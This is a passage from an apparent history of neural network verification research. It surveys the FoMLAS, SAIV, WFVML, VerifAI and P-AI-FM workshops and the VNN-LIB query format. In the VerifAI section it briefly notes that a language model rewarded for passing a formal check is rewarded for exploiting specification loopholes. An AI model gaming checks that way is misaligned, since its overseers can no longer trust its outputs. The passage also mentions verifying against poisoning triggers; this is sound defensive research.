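Some of the newcomers came from outside formal methods. By a rough sorting, two of the nine papers in 2024 came from groups that work mainly in machine learning or in AI more broadly. One, by Ningsheng Zhao and colleagues, analyses the errors in Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction into a contribution from each input. The other, by Annelot Bosman, Anna Münz, Holger Hoos and Jan van Rijn, uses verifiers to look for unfairness between classes. For each image, a verifier can be used to find how large a change the network provably tolerates. This limit was one thirtieth for the point (0.5, 0.2) in the worked example at the start. If the distribution of these limits over many images is lower for one class than for the others, the network is less robust on that class, even when its average accuracy looks fine.

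The clearest mixture of fields in the earlier volumes is a paper on networks that process language, in FoMLAS's *Proceedings of the 6th Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). Its eight authors include Komendantskaya and Omri Isac from formal methods and Verena Rieser and Tanvi Dinkar from natural language processing. The same volume has a paper on VNN-LIB by Pulina, Tacchella and two colleagues.

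Machine learning ideas appeared in these proceedings more often than machine learning researchers did. Natalia Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and two co-authors contributed a 2022 paper on differentiable logics, which turn a logical property into a penalty that training can reduce. A simple version would replace the property y0 > y1 from the worked example with the penalty max(0, y1 − y0). This penalty is 0 at the centre of the square and 0.05 at the corner (0.45, 0.25), where the outputs are 0.65 and 0.70. Training would adjust the network's parameters to reduce the penalty at that corner. Certified training instead penalises an upper bound on the worst case.

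Another paper in the 2022 volume, by Klas Leino and colleagues, describes how to change the network so that the property cannot fail. The method adds a final layer that checks the outputs against a rule about their order and rearranges them if they break it. If the rule is that class 0 must win throughout the square, the layer would swap 0.65 and 0.70 at that corner. This removes the need to search for counterexamples to the rule, but if the rule is wrong for some input, the network will always give the wrong answer there.

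### The programme committees

The next table sorts the committee members of 2019, 2022 and 2024, including chairs, by the conferences that published most of their work at the time. Programming languages, automated reasoning and control theory count as formal methods. The middle column lists people with a substantial share of their papers in both formal methods and machine learning, including security researchers who study the robustness of networks. Lomuscio and Narodytska often publish at general AI conferences, but they count as formal methods because their work there is mostly about logic and verification. Others would sort a few names differently.

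| Committee | Formal methods | Both | Machine learning | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FoMLAS 2019 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| FoMLAS 2022 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| SAIV 2024 | 31 | 4 | 2 | 37 |

People from outside formal methods, counting both of the last two groups, made up 14% of the committee in 2019, 17% in 2022 and 16% in 2024, while the committee more than doubled in size. The two members from machine learning proper, Linyi Li of the University of Illinois and Kaidi Xu of Drexel University, joined in 2024. Both work on certified robustness.

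Of the people who worked in both formal methods and machine learning, only Suman Jana, who had given an invited talk at Stanford, served on all three committees. Gagandeep Singh and Yuhao Zhang served on two. Martin Vechev served in 2019 and Abhinav Verma in 2024. The series therefore depended on very few people for its regular contact with machine learning, especially on Jana for most of its first years.

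The merger with WOLVERINE, which aimed to mix formal methods and machine learning, could have made the committee more balanced. Between 2022 and 2024 it gained 21 members and lost two, but 18 of the new members work in formal methods. They include well-known figures such as Thomas Henzinger and Alessandro Abate, so the merger strengthened SAIV's standing among verification researchers far more than it broadened the committee's range of fields.

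These lists may make SAIV look more one-sided than it was. Reviewing takes time, and the people most willing to do it are those who publish at the meeting. A machine learning researcher might attend or present a poster without ever joining a committee. If so, the invited speakers should be a better guide to whom the organisers wanted to attend, because organisers can invite anyone.

### The invited speakers

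The programmes for 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026 list 13 individual speakers, not counting a tutorial and two reports on VNN-COMP. The 2024 calls list none. By the rule used for the committees, seven of the 13 come from formal methods, three come from machine learning and two belong to both communities. The other speaker, Nora Ammann, belongs to neither community and works for the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British research funder.

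| Year | Formal methods | Both | Machine learning | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | – | Suman Jana | – | – |
| 2023 | Corina Păsăreanu | – | – | – |
| 2025 | Luca Arnaboldi, Andreea Costea, Guillermo Perez, Masaki Waga | – | Eleonora Giunchiglia | Nora Ammann |
| 2026 | Armando Solar-Lezama, Lars Lindemann | Đorđe Žikelić | Sara Magliacane, Lenka Tětková | – |

Jana's 2022 talk was about branch and bound. The worked example split the square of inputs, but many current tools split an undecided ReLU, one whose input could have either sign. This works better when a network has thousands of inputs but only some of its ReLUs are undecided. Each case leaves fewer undecided ReLUs, which tightens the kind of fast bounds that machine learning researchers developed. An audience of formal methods researchers would have recognised the case analysis from their own solvers and could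 learn the bounds from Jana.

Three of the 13 speakers work in machine learning, a larger share than the two out of 37 committee members, and all three spoke in the last two editions for which there are lists. None of them is mainly known for neural network verification. Giunchiglia trains networks to respect logical constraints, and Magliacane studies how to learn about causes and effects from data. The title of Tětková's talk, according to *announcement SAIV 2026*, is *Latent space navigation – interpretation, probing and steering*. A latent space is the set of internal values a network calculates between its input and its output. Probing means training a small classifier on those values to find out what information they contain, and steering means changing them to alter the network's behaviour.

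These choices suggest that the organisers sought machine learning researchers with something new to tell a verification audience. That may be a good way to start a conversation, but it is less likely to lead to a shared tool, since researchers who probe a language model and researchers who prove bounds on its outputs have few methods in common so far. The machine learning researchers closest to the subject, who devise fast bounds and train networks for certification, appeared at these meetings mainly in connection with VNN-COMP. One of them, Mark Müller, gave the 2022 report on the competition with Christopher Brix.

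Giacobbe and Lukina write that round-table discussions followed the invited talks in 2025. WOLVERINE had also used discussion tables, and this may be the feature that SAIV most clearly kept from it.

### Presentation-only papers

The organisers relied mainly on presentation-only papers to attract researchers who publish elsewhere. These papers may also be under review at another conference. The committee decides whether to give each one a slot, but they are not published in the proceedings.

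When Katz and Narodytska added the category in 2019, they said it would give attendees access to important developments they "may be unaware of". SAIV gave the same reason in 2024, but its 2026 call was more ambitious. SAIV wanted to integrate researchers from the two communities, whose papers it said were scattered across many conferences, and to give attendees a wide picture of recent work. The earlier reason would justify inviting a formal methods researcher with a paper at TACAS just as well as a machine learning researcher with one at ICLR, while the 2026 call makes bringing in machine learning researchers part of the aim.

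Nine of the 17 papers presented at FoMLAS 2022 were left out of the proceedings, as were eight of the 14 presented in 2023. According to the 2022 preface, the eight papers included that year were original work that had not appeared before. The figures for omitted papers are upper limits on the number of presentation-only papers, because authors could also leave out extended abstracts about unfinished work. The prefaces don't list the omitted papers or their authors, so anywhere from none to most of them could have come from machine learning.

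The SAIV figures are even harder to interpret. The 28 submissions counted in 2025 were original papers, extended abstracts and case studies, and did not include presentation-only papers. Giacobbe and Lukina report more than 20 posters, some on peer-reviewed results and some on unfinished work, but don't say how many came from each field. There were also 13 refereed papers and six invited talks, so most of what people presented in Zagreb may have been outside the refereed papers.

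The presentation-only category may not have drawn many machine learning researchers, because they would still have needed to make a separate trip to CAV. Katz's 2019 call expected at least one author of each accepted paper to attend. A formal methods researcher with a paper at CAV was already there and could give a second talk for the price of two more hotel nights. The category therefore probably most benefited people who would have come anyway.

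A list of the talks with each paper's original venue would settle this. If a third of the presentation-only papers had first appeared at ICML, NeurIPS or ICLR, the category would have served the purpose set out in the 2026 call, even if the papers came from formal methods researchers who had learned to publish at those conferences. The committee lists are slight evidence that it did not. Machine learning researchers who kept attending would eventually have been natural candidates for the committee, but by 2024 it had only two members from machine learning.

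### A scope in two directions

FoMLAS focused on applying formal methods to systems with learned parts. Its 2019 topics were all within that scope, from constraint solving and mixed integer programming to testing and the analysis of closed-loop systems. SAIV kept those topics and added the use of AI in formal methods. The 2024 call includes machine learning for theorem proving, automated reasoning, and the synthesis of programs and controllers. Giacobbe and Lukina describe the scope in 2025 as two broad areas, formal methods for AI and AI for formal methods.

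Two of the nine papers in the 2024 volume belong to the second area, which covers work that FoMLAS would have considered off topic. Neither paper proves anything about a neural network. Ziyan Luo and Xujie Si combine learning with symbolic reasoning to solve constrained Horn clauses, a type of logical formula that verifiers use to represent questions about programs. Chuyue Sun, Barrett and two colleagues check whether code written by a language model is consistent with an English description and with formal annotations.

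In some cases, work in the second area also requires work in the first. The 2026 call lists "differentiable proof certificates" among its topics. A certificate is a function that makes a property easy to check. Suppose a controller halves its error x at every step, and we want to show that the error shrinks towards zero. The function V(x) = |x| is a certificate because V halves at every step, whatever the value of x. It is also a small neural network, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For a complicated system, nobody knows a suitable V in advance, so researchers train a network to find one. The training data cover only some states, and the proof fails if V does not decrease at a state in between. A verifier must therefore search the whole region for a state where V does not decrease. If it finds one, the researchers add that state to the training data and try again.

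That search is neural network verification in the ordinary sense. It has an advantage over local robustness because the user of a certificate knows exactly what the network has to satisfy. This avoids the complaint, made by the verification group at Dagstuhl in 2025, that it is unclear whether the property being verified matters in practice. The networks can also be small, which suits exact solvers, because they are used only to prove something about another system.

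Whether the wider scope helped to connect the communities depends on who took it up. Machine learning researchers have shown strong interest in automated theorem proving and in programs that write verified code, so a symposium that includes these subjects has more to offer them than one on collision avoidance. Solar-Lezama, who gave the 2026 keynote, works on this kind of program synthesis. In the 2024 volume, however, Barrett, a formal methods researcher, worked on one of the two papers in the second area, and Si, who wrote the other with Luo, also comes from programming languages and verification. The new topics first attracted formal methods researchers who had started to use learning. LiVe had included similar work since before 2018.

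A wider scope also leaves less room for any one subject. The two-day programme covers both directions as well as testing, explanation and control theory, so someone who came for neural network verification would find perhaps half of the talks relevant. By a generous count, five of the nine papers in the 2024 volume verify properties of networks or measure their robustness. One of these, by Pei Huang and colleagues, checks that a network stored with fewer digits per parameter never differs from the original by more than a limit δ, which matters to engineers moving a network onto a small device. The remaining papers deal with explanation, repair and the two subjects above.

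SAIV met with FLoC in Lisbon in July 2026, and the organisers added a FLoC track as another route into the proceedings. A paper in this track had to be based on one that the same authors had submitted to CAV, IJCAR (automated reasoning), KR (representing knowledge in logic) or SAT (solvers that decide whether a logical formula can be true). The track's deadline was 1 May, five weeks after the deadline for ordinary papers, presumably so that authors could learn the outcome of their original submission before deciding whether to use the track.

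The track gave authors whose papers CAV had rejected a second chance at the same event, in a city they might already have planned to visit. It may account for some of the rise from 28 submissions to 34, although Schweitzer Online does not include a count of the papers that came through it. All four conferences belong to logic and formal methods, though KR is partly an exception because its authors consider themselves AI researchers, even if they mostly work with explicit rules rather than trained networks. The call had no corresponding track for papers submitted to ICML, but their authors could still offer SAIV a presentation-only talk or an original paper.

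## Workshops at machine-learning conferences

In July 2022, nine days before FoMLAS opened in Haifa, ICML hosted the Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning (WFVML) in Baltimore. It covered the same subject as FoMLAS, but this time the formal methods researchers had to make the extra trip. WFVML met at ICML again in 2023, and its organisers tried to take it to NeurIPS in 2024. ICLR then held two workshops that dealt mostly with language models writing code and proofs, and in 2026 AAAI held a workshop run by formal methods researchers.

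### WFVML 2022

ICML's programme for WFVML on 22 July 2022 has six half-hour invited talks, six 15-minute contributed talks, two poster sessions and a 45-minute panel. In its call for workshops, ICML (2022) had asked organisers to reserve a significant part of the day for discussion and posters. At WFVML, they took up about a quarter of the six and three-quarter hours, not counting breaks.

Three of the invited talks were about making verifiers faster. Gagandeep Singh spoke about sharing and transferring proofs, so that a verifier can reuse part of one proof in the next. M. Pawan Kumar spoke about using neural networks inside verifiers. A branch-and-bound verifier has to choose what to split next, and bad choices can multiply its work. A network trained on earlier runs may help by predicting good choices. A wrong prediction slows the verifier but can't make it unsound, because it still has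 to prove the property on every piece. Suman Jana spoke about branch and bound, which was also the subject of Jana's FoMLAS talk that summer.

The other speakers were Somayeh Sojoudi on optimisation, Changliu Liu on robotics, and Anton Dahbura on what Dahbura called the "AI uncertainty principle". None of the six speakers came from automated reasoning, the part of formal methods that produced Reluplex. However, Singh and Jana publish in both communities, and Sojoudi and Liu have backgrounds in control theory.

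By a rough count, at least eight of the 23 contributed papers have an author who works mainly on verification. These authors include Clark Barrett, Corina Păsăreanu, Alessio Lomuscio, Taylor Johnson and Stanley Bak. By comparison, machine learning and AI groups contributed a smaller share of SAIV's 2024 volume, two of its nine papers. Verification researchers also gave up little by taking part, since they could present a paper at an ICML workshop and still submit it to CAV.

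### Subjects missing from FoMLAS

The FoMLAS programme on EasyChair's website lists 17 papers for that summer. The next table groups the papers from both workshops by main subject, based mostly on their titles, and each paper appears in only one row.

| Main subject | WFVML 2022 | FoMLAS 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifying or measuring a trained network | 6 | 6 |
| Training or designing networks for verification | 4 | 1 |
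| Control and dynamical systems | 4 | 1 |
| Fairness, privacy and explanation | 3 | 0 |
| Randomized smoothing | 2 | 0 |
| Repair and correction | 1 | 2 |
| Data poisoning | 1 | 1 |
| Natural language | 1 | 1 |
| Networks inside computer systems | 1 | 1 |
| Specifications | 0 | 2 |
| Compression and ensembles | 0 | 2 |

The two workshops were most alike in the first row. A WFVML paper on a complete verifier for polynomial networks, which have no ReLUs, and a FoMLAS paper on tighter bounds by Lomuscio and two colleagues would each have suited the other workshop.

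Randomized smoothing had no counterpart in Haifa, and it shows how differently machine learning researchers may think about a guarantee. The method changes the classifier instead of analysing the original one. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the class that wins most often. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p > ½, the answer cannot change for any input within a straight-line distance of

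σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In the worked example at the start, the margin at the point (0.5, 0.2) is 0.1. With σ = 0.1, about 67% of noisy copies fall in class 0, and the formula gives a radius of 0.045. That is exactly the distance from the point to the line where the class changes, though only because the example is linear.

The method runs the network without looking inside it, so it works on networks far too large for an exact solver. However, the guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network. It is also statistical, because p has to be estimated. With 10,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, the radius in the example shrinks to about 0.041. A strict formal methods reader would say this isn't a proof, but one of the two WFVML papers on smoothing, by Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein, was about soundness. They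 showed that rounding errors can make the guarantee false and proposed a version that accounts for them. Three years later, Szász and colleagues used rounding to mislead verifiers.

FoMLAS had nothing on fairness, privacy or explanation either. Haitham Khedr and Yasser Shoukry's CertiFair aims to certify that a network treats similar people alike across its whole input space. One way to check this is to run two copies of the network on inputs that differ only in, say, a person's sex, and search for a pair that gets different decisions. Ordinary verification tools can do this, so FoMLAS probably lacked such papers more because of its interest in autonomous systems than because of any technical obstacle. The privacy paper used Lipschitz limits of the kind in Marta Kwiatkowska's Oxford talk. These limit how much a small change to the input can change the output, and the lower the limit, the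 less noise has to be added to hide the input.

FoMLAS's one paper on training, about differentiable logics, started from a logical formula and turned it into a penalty. At the other workshop, Alessandro De Palma, Rudy Bunel, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues started from a verifier. Their method trains on simulated attacks and adds an interval-based penalty that takes little compute. This penalty narrows the gap between the network's true behaviour and the verifier's approximation, so that branch and bound can later finish the proof. Patrick Henriksen, Francesco Leofante and Lomuscio changed the network's design, replacing the ReLU with a version that multiplies negative inputs by a learned slope. As that slope approaches 1, the function approaches a straight line and the verifier's bounds become tighter.

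Both workshops had a paper on data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training examples. The WFVML paper, by Wenxiao Wang, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, gives a guarantee about the training procedure. In the basic form of this defence, a developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and lets the classifiers vote. Suppose 50 classifiers vote 30 to 20 for class 0. Changing one example affects one classifier and reduces the lead by at most two votes, so the decision survives any four changes. Wang and colleagues improved on this by letting the parts overlap in a controlled way. In the FoMLAS paper, Youcheng Sun, Păsăreanu and two colleagues used a verifier to search a finished network for a trigger, a small pattern that makes the network give the attacker's chosen answer.

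WFVML extended earlier formal methods work most in control. Katz and colleagues had verified the ACAS Xu networks one at a time. Bak and Dung Tran studied whether two aircraft would avoid each other if one followed the networks' advice. Starting from a collision, they worked backwards through the states that could lead to it. They found that the networks were unsafe, even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flew straight. The earlier proofs were still correct, but they covered narrower properties.

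FoMLAS covered topics that WFVML did not. Two of its papers were about how to write specifications. In another, Omri Isac, Barrett, Min Zhang and Katz had a verifier produce a proof that a separate program can check. In the worked example with ε = 0.03, such a proof is very short. The input region gives x0 ≥ 0.47 and x1 ≤ 0.23, so x0 − 2x1 ≥ 0.01, which contradicts the claim that class 1 could win. A reader can check this arithmetic without trusting the solver that found the proof. People in formal methods have long worried about bugs in their own tools, but no paper presented at WFVML in 2022 addressed that problem.

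### WFVML 2023

The second WFVML took place in Honolulu on 28 July 2023. ICML's *2nd Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning* lists eight confirmed invited speakers, a panel, and contributed talks and posters. The ten organisers, none of whom had chaired FoMLAS, included Zico Kolter, Martin Vechev, Sojoudi, Mark Müller, Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh (ICML, 2023). Zhang and Hsieh had written RecurJac, one of the tools at VNN19, with one other co-author.

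The invited speakers, however, now included people from formal methods. In *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Kwiatkowska (2023) summarised methods for networks whose parameters are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. For such a network, a verifier can bound the probability that randomly drawn parameters satisfy a property for every input in the region. Suppose the margin in the worked example were x0 − w·x1, with w uniformly distributed between 1.5 and 2.5. For ε = 0.03, the property holds when 0.47 − 0.23w is positive, which requires w to be below about 2.04. The network is therefore robust with a probability of about 54%.

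*Certifying Robustness* (Albarghouthi and Zhang, 2023) combined a guarantee against poisoned training data with one against altered inputs, drawing on voting schemes and certification at test time. Aws Albarghouthi had co-chaired FoMLAS two years earlier. Singh gave the talk *Trust and Safety with Certified AI* (2023) at ICML the same day, almost certainly at this workshop, and argued that a finite test set cannot ensure that a network is safe on unseen inputs.

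ICML's *Morning Poster Session* and *Afternoon Poster Session* together list 23 papers, the same number as in 2022. Sorted in the same way, five present methods for verifying trained networks, four deal with control or reinforcement learning, and three with certified training or network design. Two concern fairness and related causal questions, and two concern explanation. Data poisoning was no longer a poster topic, though Albarghouthi and Zhang spoke about it.

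Three of the remaining papers use statistical methods to estimate how robust or accurate a model is instead of proving that it is never wrong. A paper by Luca Marzari and colleagues, one of the five on verification, also replaces the yes-or-no answer with a quantity, the number of unsafe inputs. In the worked example, the property is false for ε = 0.05, but it fails on only one sixteenth of the square. A developer who can't make a network perfect may find that figure more useful than "false". Ten thousand random samples would usually estimate it to within half a percentage point of the true 6.25%. Formal methods researchers tend to distrust sampling because it is unsound as a proof, but FoMLAS had included a paper with a similar idea in 2022. That paper, by Natan Levy and Katz, estimates the probability that a random change to an input causes a misclassification, according to its abstract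 on EasyChair.

Müller and Vechev, with Yuhao Mao and Marc Fischer, presented two papers on certified training. One examined why training with interval bounds works so well, which Kaulen and colleagues still found surprising in 2026. The benchmark paper's four authors all worked for Chongqing Changan Automobile, a Chinese carmaker, and tested verification on networks for autonomous driving.

WFVML 2023 can't be fully compared with FoMLAS 2023, because 14 papers were presented at FoMLAS but its proceedings contain only seven articles. One of the seven, by Pulina, Tacchella and two colleagues, is about the VNN-LIB format, while no poster title at WFVML that year mentions file formats. Standardisation seems to have remained a formal methods concern, at least as a subject for papers.

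Only one of the 23 posters had language models in its title. In it, Charles Jin and Martin Rinard of MIT asked whether a language model trained on programs learns anything about what the programs mean. The next workshops moved toward language models.

### Papers without proceedings

Like most workshops at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, WFVML published no formal proceedings. A workshop on topology, algebra and geometry, held at ICML on the same day as WFVML 2023, was an exception and published all its accepted papers in a volume of *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*.

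*Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025* (Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou, 2025) sets out rules that go further. It describes workshops as an informal place to discuss work in progress, excludes work already published at conferences "on machine learning or related fields", and asks organisers to discourage finished machine learning work. Excluding published work keeps workshops from repeating the main conference, but it could also exclude the papers that formal methods researchers would most want machine learning researchers to see. It is unclear whether a CAV paper on neural networks counts as published in a related field. FoMLAS and SAIV adopted presentation-only papers so that researchers could present such work to the other field.

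Informal publication leaves an uneven record. ICML's 2022 programme links to a document for only six of the 23 papers, but it has video of almost every session, including the 45-minute panel discussion, which FoMLAS's Springer volume can't offer. Most of the ICML papers are therefore unavailable in the form the audience first saw. Many probably appeared later, perhaps with a new title, new experiments or more authors, and the later versions often won't mention the workshop.

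The author lists are unreliable too. The 2022 programme lists NN4SysBench, a paper on verifying networks in computer systems, with five authors as a talk and two as a poster. Huan Zhang and Changliu Liu are among the three missing from the poster entry. A count of joint papers would therefore differ slightly depending on which entry was used. The paper's networks also appear among the VNN-COMP benchmarks. The 2023 posters include a paper with a co-author named "John Doe (Dark Matter)", presumably a placeholder. ICML's overview of the 2023 schedule gives times but no titles, so readers have to piece the programme together from the pages for individual sessions.

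The German research organisation Fraunhofer lists the date, city and acronym in its catalogue entry *Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning 2022* (2022). Attendance and submission figures are harder to find. NeurIPS requires anyone proposing a workshop that has met before to state how many papers it received and accepted and how many people came, so the best attendance figures for WFVML may be in the unpublished proposal its organisers sent to NeurIPS in 2024.

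### The NeurIPS proposal

That proposal was for a one-day meeting in Vancouver on 14 or 15 December 2024. The organisers changed "of" to "and" in the title, making it the Workshop on Formal Verification and Machine Learning. They made the change to include machine learning used to verify ordinary software as well as the verification of machine learning. SAIV had widened its scope in the same way that year.

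The workshop's organisers wrote on its website that researchers verifying learned systems and those using learning to verify software both worked where the two fields meet, but "different target audiences and, thus, conferences of choice have limited their interaction" (WFVML, 2024). They wanted to bridge the gap between the formal verification and machine learning communities. They wrote this in a proposal after two editions at ICML, so they had good reason to advertise earlier success, but also a reason to make the gap sound large, since a proposal needs a problem to solve. Still, their explanation matches the pattern of conferences and committees in the earlier years.

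*Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists 56 workshops accepted from 204 proposals, and WFVML is not among them. Salim and colleagues gave no reasons for individual rejections, but they said they had tried to balance research areas and had also rejected many strong proposals about large language models. The decision therefore isn't evidence that the reviewers thought verification unimportant. The accepted workshops closest to the subject were on adversarial machine learning, safe generative AI and mathematical reasoning.

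NeurIPS appears never to have held a workshop devoted to formal verification between 2017 and 2026. This conclusion is firm for 2024 and tentative for other years, because a small workshop with an unfamiliar title is easy to miss among so many. NeurIPS (2026) announced 102 workshops for this December. The conference has hosted workshops on several related subjects, including one in 2022 on robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, in which verification would have been one approach among many.

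Formal proof also came up at MATH-AI (2025), a NeurIPS workshop on mathematical reasoning. The schedule includes a talk by Max Tegmark of MIT on programs that an AI system writes together with a proof of correctness. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof-checking language Lean, spoke next. Neither talk was about proving properties of a neural network.

### VerifAI at ICLR

ICLR hosted the workshop "VerifAI: AI Verification in the Wild" in Singapore on 27 April 2025. None of its six organisers, who included Celine Lee, Ameesh Shah and Sean Welleck, had organised WFVML 2023, and VerifAI wasn't officially its successor. The workshop aimed to connect generative AI, which improves with more data and computation, with tools such as theorem provers that guarantee correctness but are hard to scale up. The organisers chose language models for code generation as a special theme.

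ICLR's *VerifAI* workshop has six keynotes, four contributed talks and a panel, and lists 32 papers. By a generous count, seven of the papers certify neural networks, train them to be certifiable, or prove properties of systems that a network controls. They include a verifier for image classifiers, randomized smoothing for models that combine images and text, and an exact guarantee against mislabelled training data, which was one of the contributed talks. Another 23 papers are about language models, mostly for writing code, constructing proofs or solving reasoning problems. Two years earlier, WFVML had one paper on language models.

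The contributed talk on AlphaVerus, a system by Pranjal Aggarwal, Bryan Parno and Welleck, is a good example of the new subject. A language model writes a program in Rust, together with a proof that the program meets its specification. Verus, a verification tool for Rust, accepts or rejects the proof, and its error messages guide the next attempt. Because Verus checks each answer, the language model itself does not need to be verified, however large or opaque it is.

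This avoids the scaling problem that neural network verification has had from the start. It also suits formal methods researchers, who know much more about specifying programs than about specifying what counts as a picture of a cat. But the guarantee covers only what the specification states. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Rewarding a language model for passing the check also rewards it for exploiting such loopholes.

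Several papers at VerifAI also used "verifier" in a sense that formal methods researchers would not accept. In work on reasoning, a verifier is often another trained model that scores a proposed answer, and it can be wrong. Suppose a language model solves a problem correctly in one attempt out of ten. With a sound and complete checker, 20 independent attempts produce a correct, accepted answer with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and every accepted answer is correct. If the checker instead accepts all correct answers but also one in ten of the wrong ones, then out of 100 attempts it accepts, on average, ten correct answers and nine wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 53% of the time. More attempts don't improve that figure. The shared term may have helped VerifAI attract both communities while obscuring how different their standards are.

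Eleven authors at VerifAI 2025 had previously appeared on a WFVML programme. Five were still certifying neural networks or systems controlled by them: Max-Lion Schumacher, Marco Huber, Nicola Franco, Stephan Günnemann and Haoze Wu. The other six had turned to language models. One of them, Vechev, co-wrote a paper on a mathematical reasoning benchmark and another on using a programming language's type rules to stop a model from writing invalid code. The remaining five were Singh, Sasa Misailovic, Shubham Ugare, Debangshu Banerjee and Tarun Suresh. In 2023 exactly these five had presented a paper on the continuous verification of neural networks, and in 2025 they presented one on restricting a language model's output to a given format while leaving the model free to reason.

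Singh was also still working on the older subject, and presented *Neural Abstract Interpretation* with Shaurya Gomber. The paper concerned using networks to perform abstract interpretation, the technique that Vechev's group had adapted in 2018 to verify networks. Solar-Lezama and two colleagues had a paper on using language models for the same purpose. Some participants from other earlier meetings had moved in similar directions. Parno had co-written the 2022 FoMLAS paper on self-correcting networks, and Seshia, who co-organised the 2017 Dagstuhl seminar, contributed a paper on learning automata from demonstrations and natural language.

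Many of the machine learning researchers most closely tied to WFVML were absent from the VerifAI programme, including Kolter, Huan Zhang, Hsieh, Jana and Kumar. The programme does not show whether they had lost interest, were busy elsewhere or did not think of VerifAI as their workshop.

The second VerifAI took place on 26 April 2026, with Solar-Lezama now among the organisers. ICLR's *VerifAI-2* (2026) lists 33 contributions by author but not by title, so they can't be counted by subject. Four of the 33 have authors from WFVML. Three come from Singh's group in Illinois, and Haoze Wu and Suresh are both co-authors on the fourth. The organisers' website listed WFVML and SAIV as related venues, next to workshops on code generation and mathematical reasoning, but few people from WFVML or SAIV had followed the subject to ICLR.

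### Post-AI Formal Methods at AAAI

Formal methods researchers set up their own workshop, the Workshop on Post-AI Formal Methods, at the AAAI conference in Singapore on 26 January 2026. AAAI covers AI in general, including logic and planning, so it was more familiar to them than ICML or NeurIPS. Noa Izsak, Andoni Rodriguez and Đorđe Žikelić chaired the workshop, and all six members of its steering committee, including Katz and Moshe Vardi, work mainly in formal methods. In the announcement in ILLC's *P-AI-FM @ AAAI-26* (2025), the organisers said they wanted to bring the formal methods and AI communities together.

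Their submission rules were almost the reverse of those at NeurIPS. P-AI-FM (2025) invited papers that had appeared since 2024 at CAV, TACAS, NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and several other conferences. It also took papers submitted to AAAI's main conference, accepted or not. A separate track was for early ideas, open problems and unfinished work. The proceedings were non-archival.

Izsak's account in Abbasi-Asl, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2026 AAAI Conference*, gives attendance figures, which are missing for WFVML. The audience never fell below 35 people and peaked at more than 55. The committee accepted 16 of 20 submissions. Izsak also described the workshop as the first dedicated gathering of the area "under a common banner". This is hard to accept unless the area is defined narrowly, because AAAI had hosted VNN19 seven years before and FoMLAS began even earlier.

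The three invited speakers all have backgrounds in formal methods. Soonho Kong of Amazon Web Services spoke on automated reasoning tools, Hana Chockler of King's College London on causality and explanation, and Jin Song Dong of the National University of Singapore on safety-critical systems. The organisers led a closing panel on what it means to trust a system that nobody explicitly designed. Izsak reports that participants thought good test performance alone could not guarantee reliability, particularly where the stakes are high.

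## The VNN-LIB standard for verification queries

After the Stanford symposium in March 2019, Armando Tacchella and Clark Barrett had to turn an hour's discussion of benchmark formats into something others could use. Both had relevant experience. Barrett had co-written SMT-LIB, the model for the new format. Tacchella had co-written a review of twelve years of contests between solvers for another kind of logical formula, and those contests also relied on shared problems.

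VNN-LIB, the format that came out of this effort, combines a network format from machine learning with a property language from formal methods. That makes it the best candidate for a standard that both communities share.

### From an agreement to a requirement

The first VNN-COMP, in 2020, did not impose a common format. The organisers have required VNN-LIB since 2021, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). They adopted a preliminary version, and tool developers seem to have learned it largely from an example parser (code that reads a file and works out its structure) by Stanley Bak, one of the organisers. In practice, the standard was what Bak's parser accepted. David Shriver later wrote a more general parser, *vnnlib*, which its documentation describes as supporting "a superset" of what Bak's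 supported.

The 2019 agreement also covered collecting benchmarks. The *Benchmarks repository in the VNN-LIB format* on GitHub holds a modest set, mostly control problems such as balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and flying an unmanned aircraft behind a manned one. The competition's collection is much larger, with 30 benchmarks containing 3,618 problems in 2026, so the competition did most of the collecting that the Stanford participants had planned.

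### The worked example as a query

The network is stored in an ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) file, which describes it as a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplication and ReLU, together with the learned parameters. Machine learning developers use the format to move trained networks between frameworks. The network in the worked example needs only one operation, multiplication by a matrix with rows (2, −1) and (1, 1).

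The property goes into a second file, in a syntax taken from SMT-LIB. The operator comes first, so `(<= a b)` means a ≤ b. Each `assert` line adds a constraint, and all the constraints have to hold at once. Leaving aside declarations of the variables, the version 1 query for ε = 0.03 is:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.47))
(assert (<= X_0 0.53))
(assert (>= X_1 0.17))
(assert (<= X_1 0.23))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
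```

The first four lines describe the square around (0.5, 0.2). The last line negates the property y0 > y1, so a tie counts as a violation.

The verifier searches for values that satisfy all five lines, where the network computes Y_0 and Y_1. There are none, because the margin is at least 0.01 throughout the square. The verifier therefore returns "unsatisfiable", which proves the property.

For ε = 0.05, the bounds in the first four lines become 0.45, 0.55, 0.15 and 0.25, and the last line stays the same. The counterexample from the opening section, (0.45, 0.25), now satisfies all five lines. The verifier returns "satisfiable" and this input, which anyone can check by running the network.

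The inversion is second nature to people who work on solvers such as Reluplex. A machine learning researcher would more naturally write down the property and expect the answer "true". With three classes, the last line has to list every way in which class 0 could lose:

```
(assert (or (<= Y_0 Y_1) (<= Y_0 Y_2)))
```

### The 2023 paper and CoCoNet

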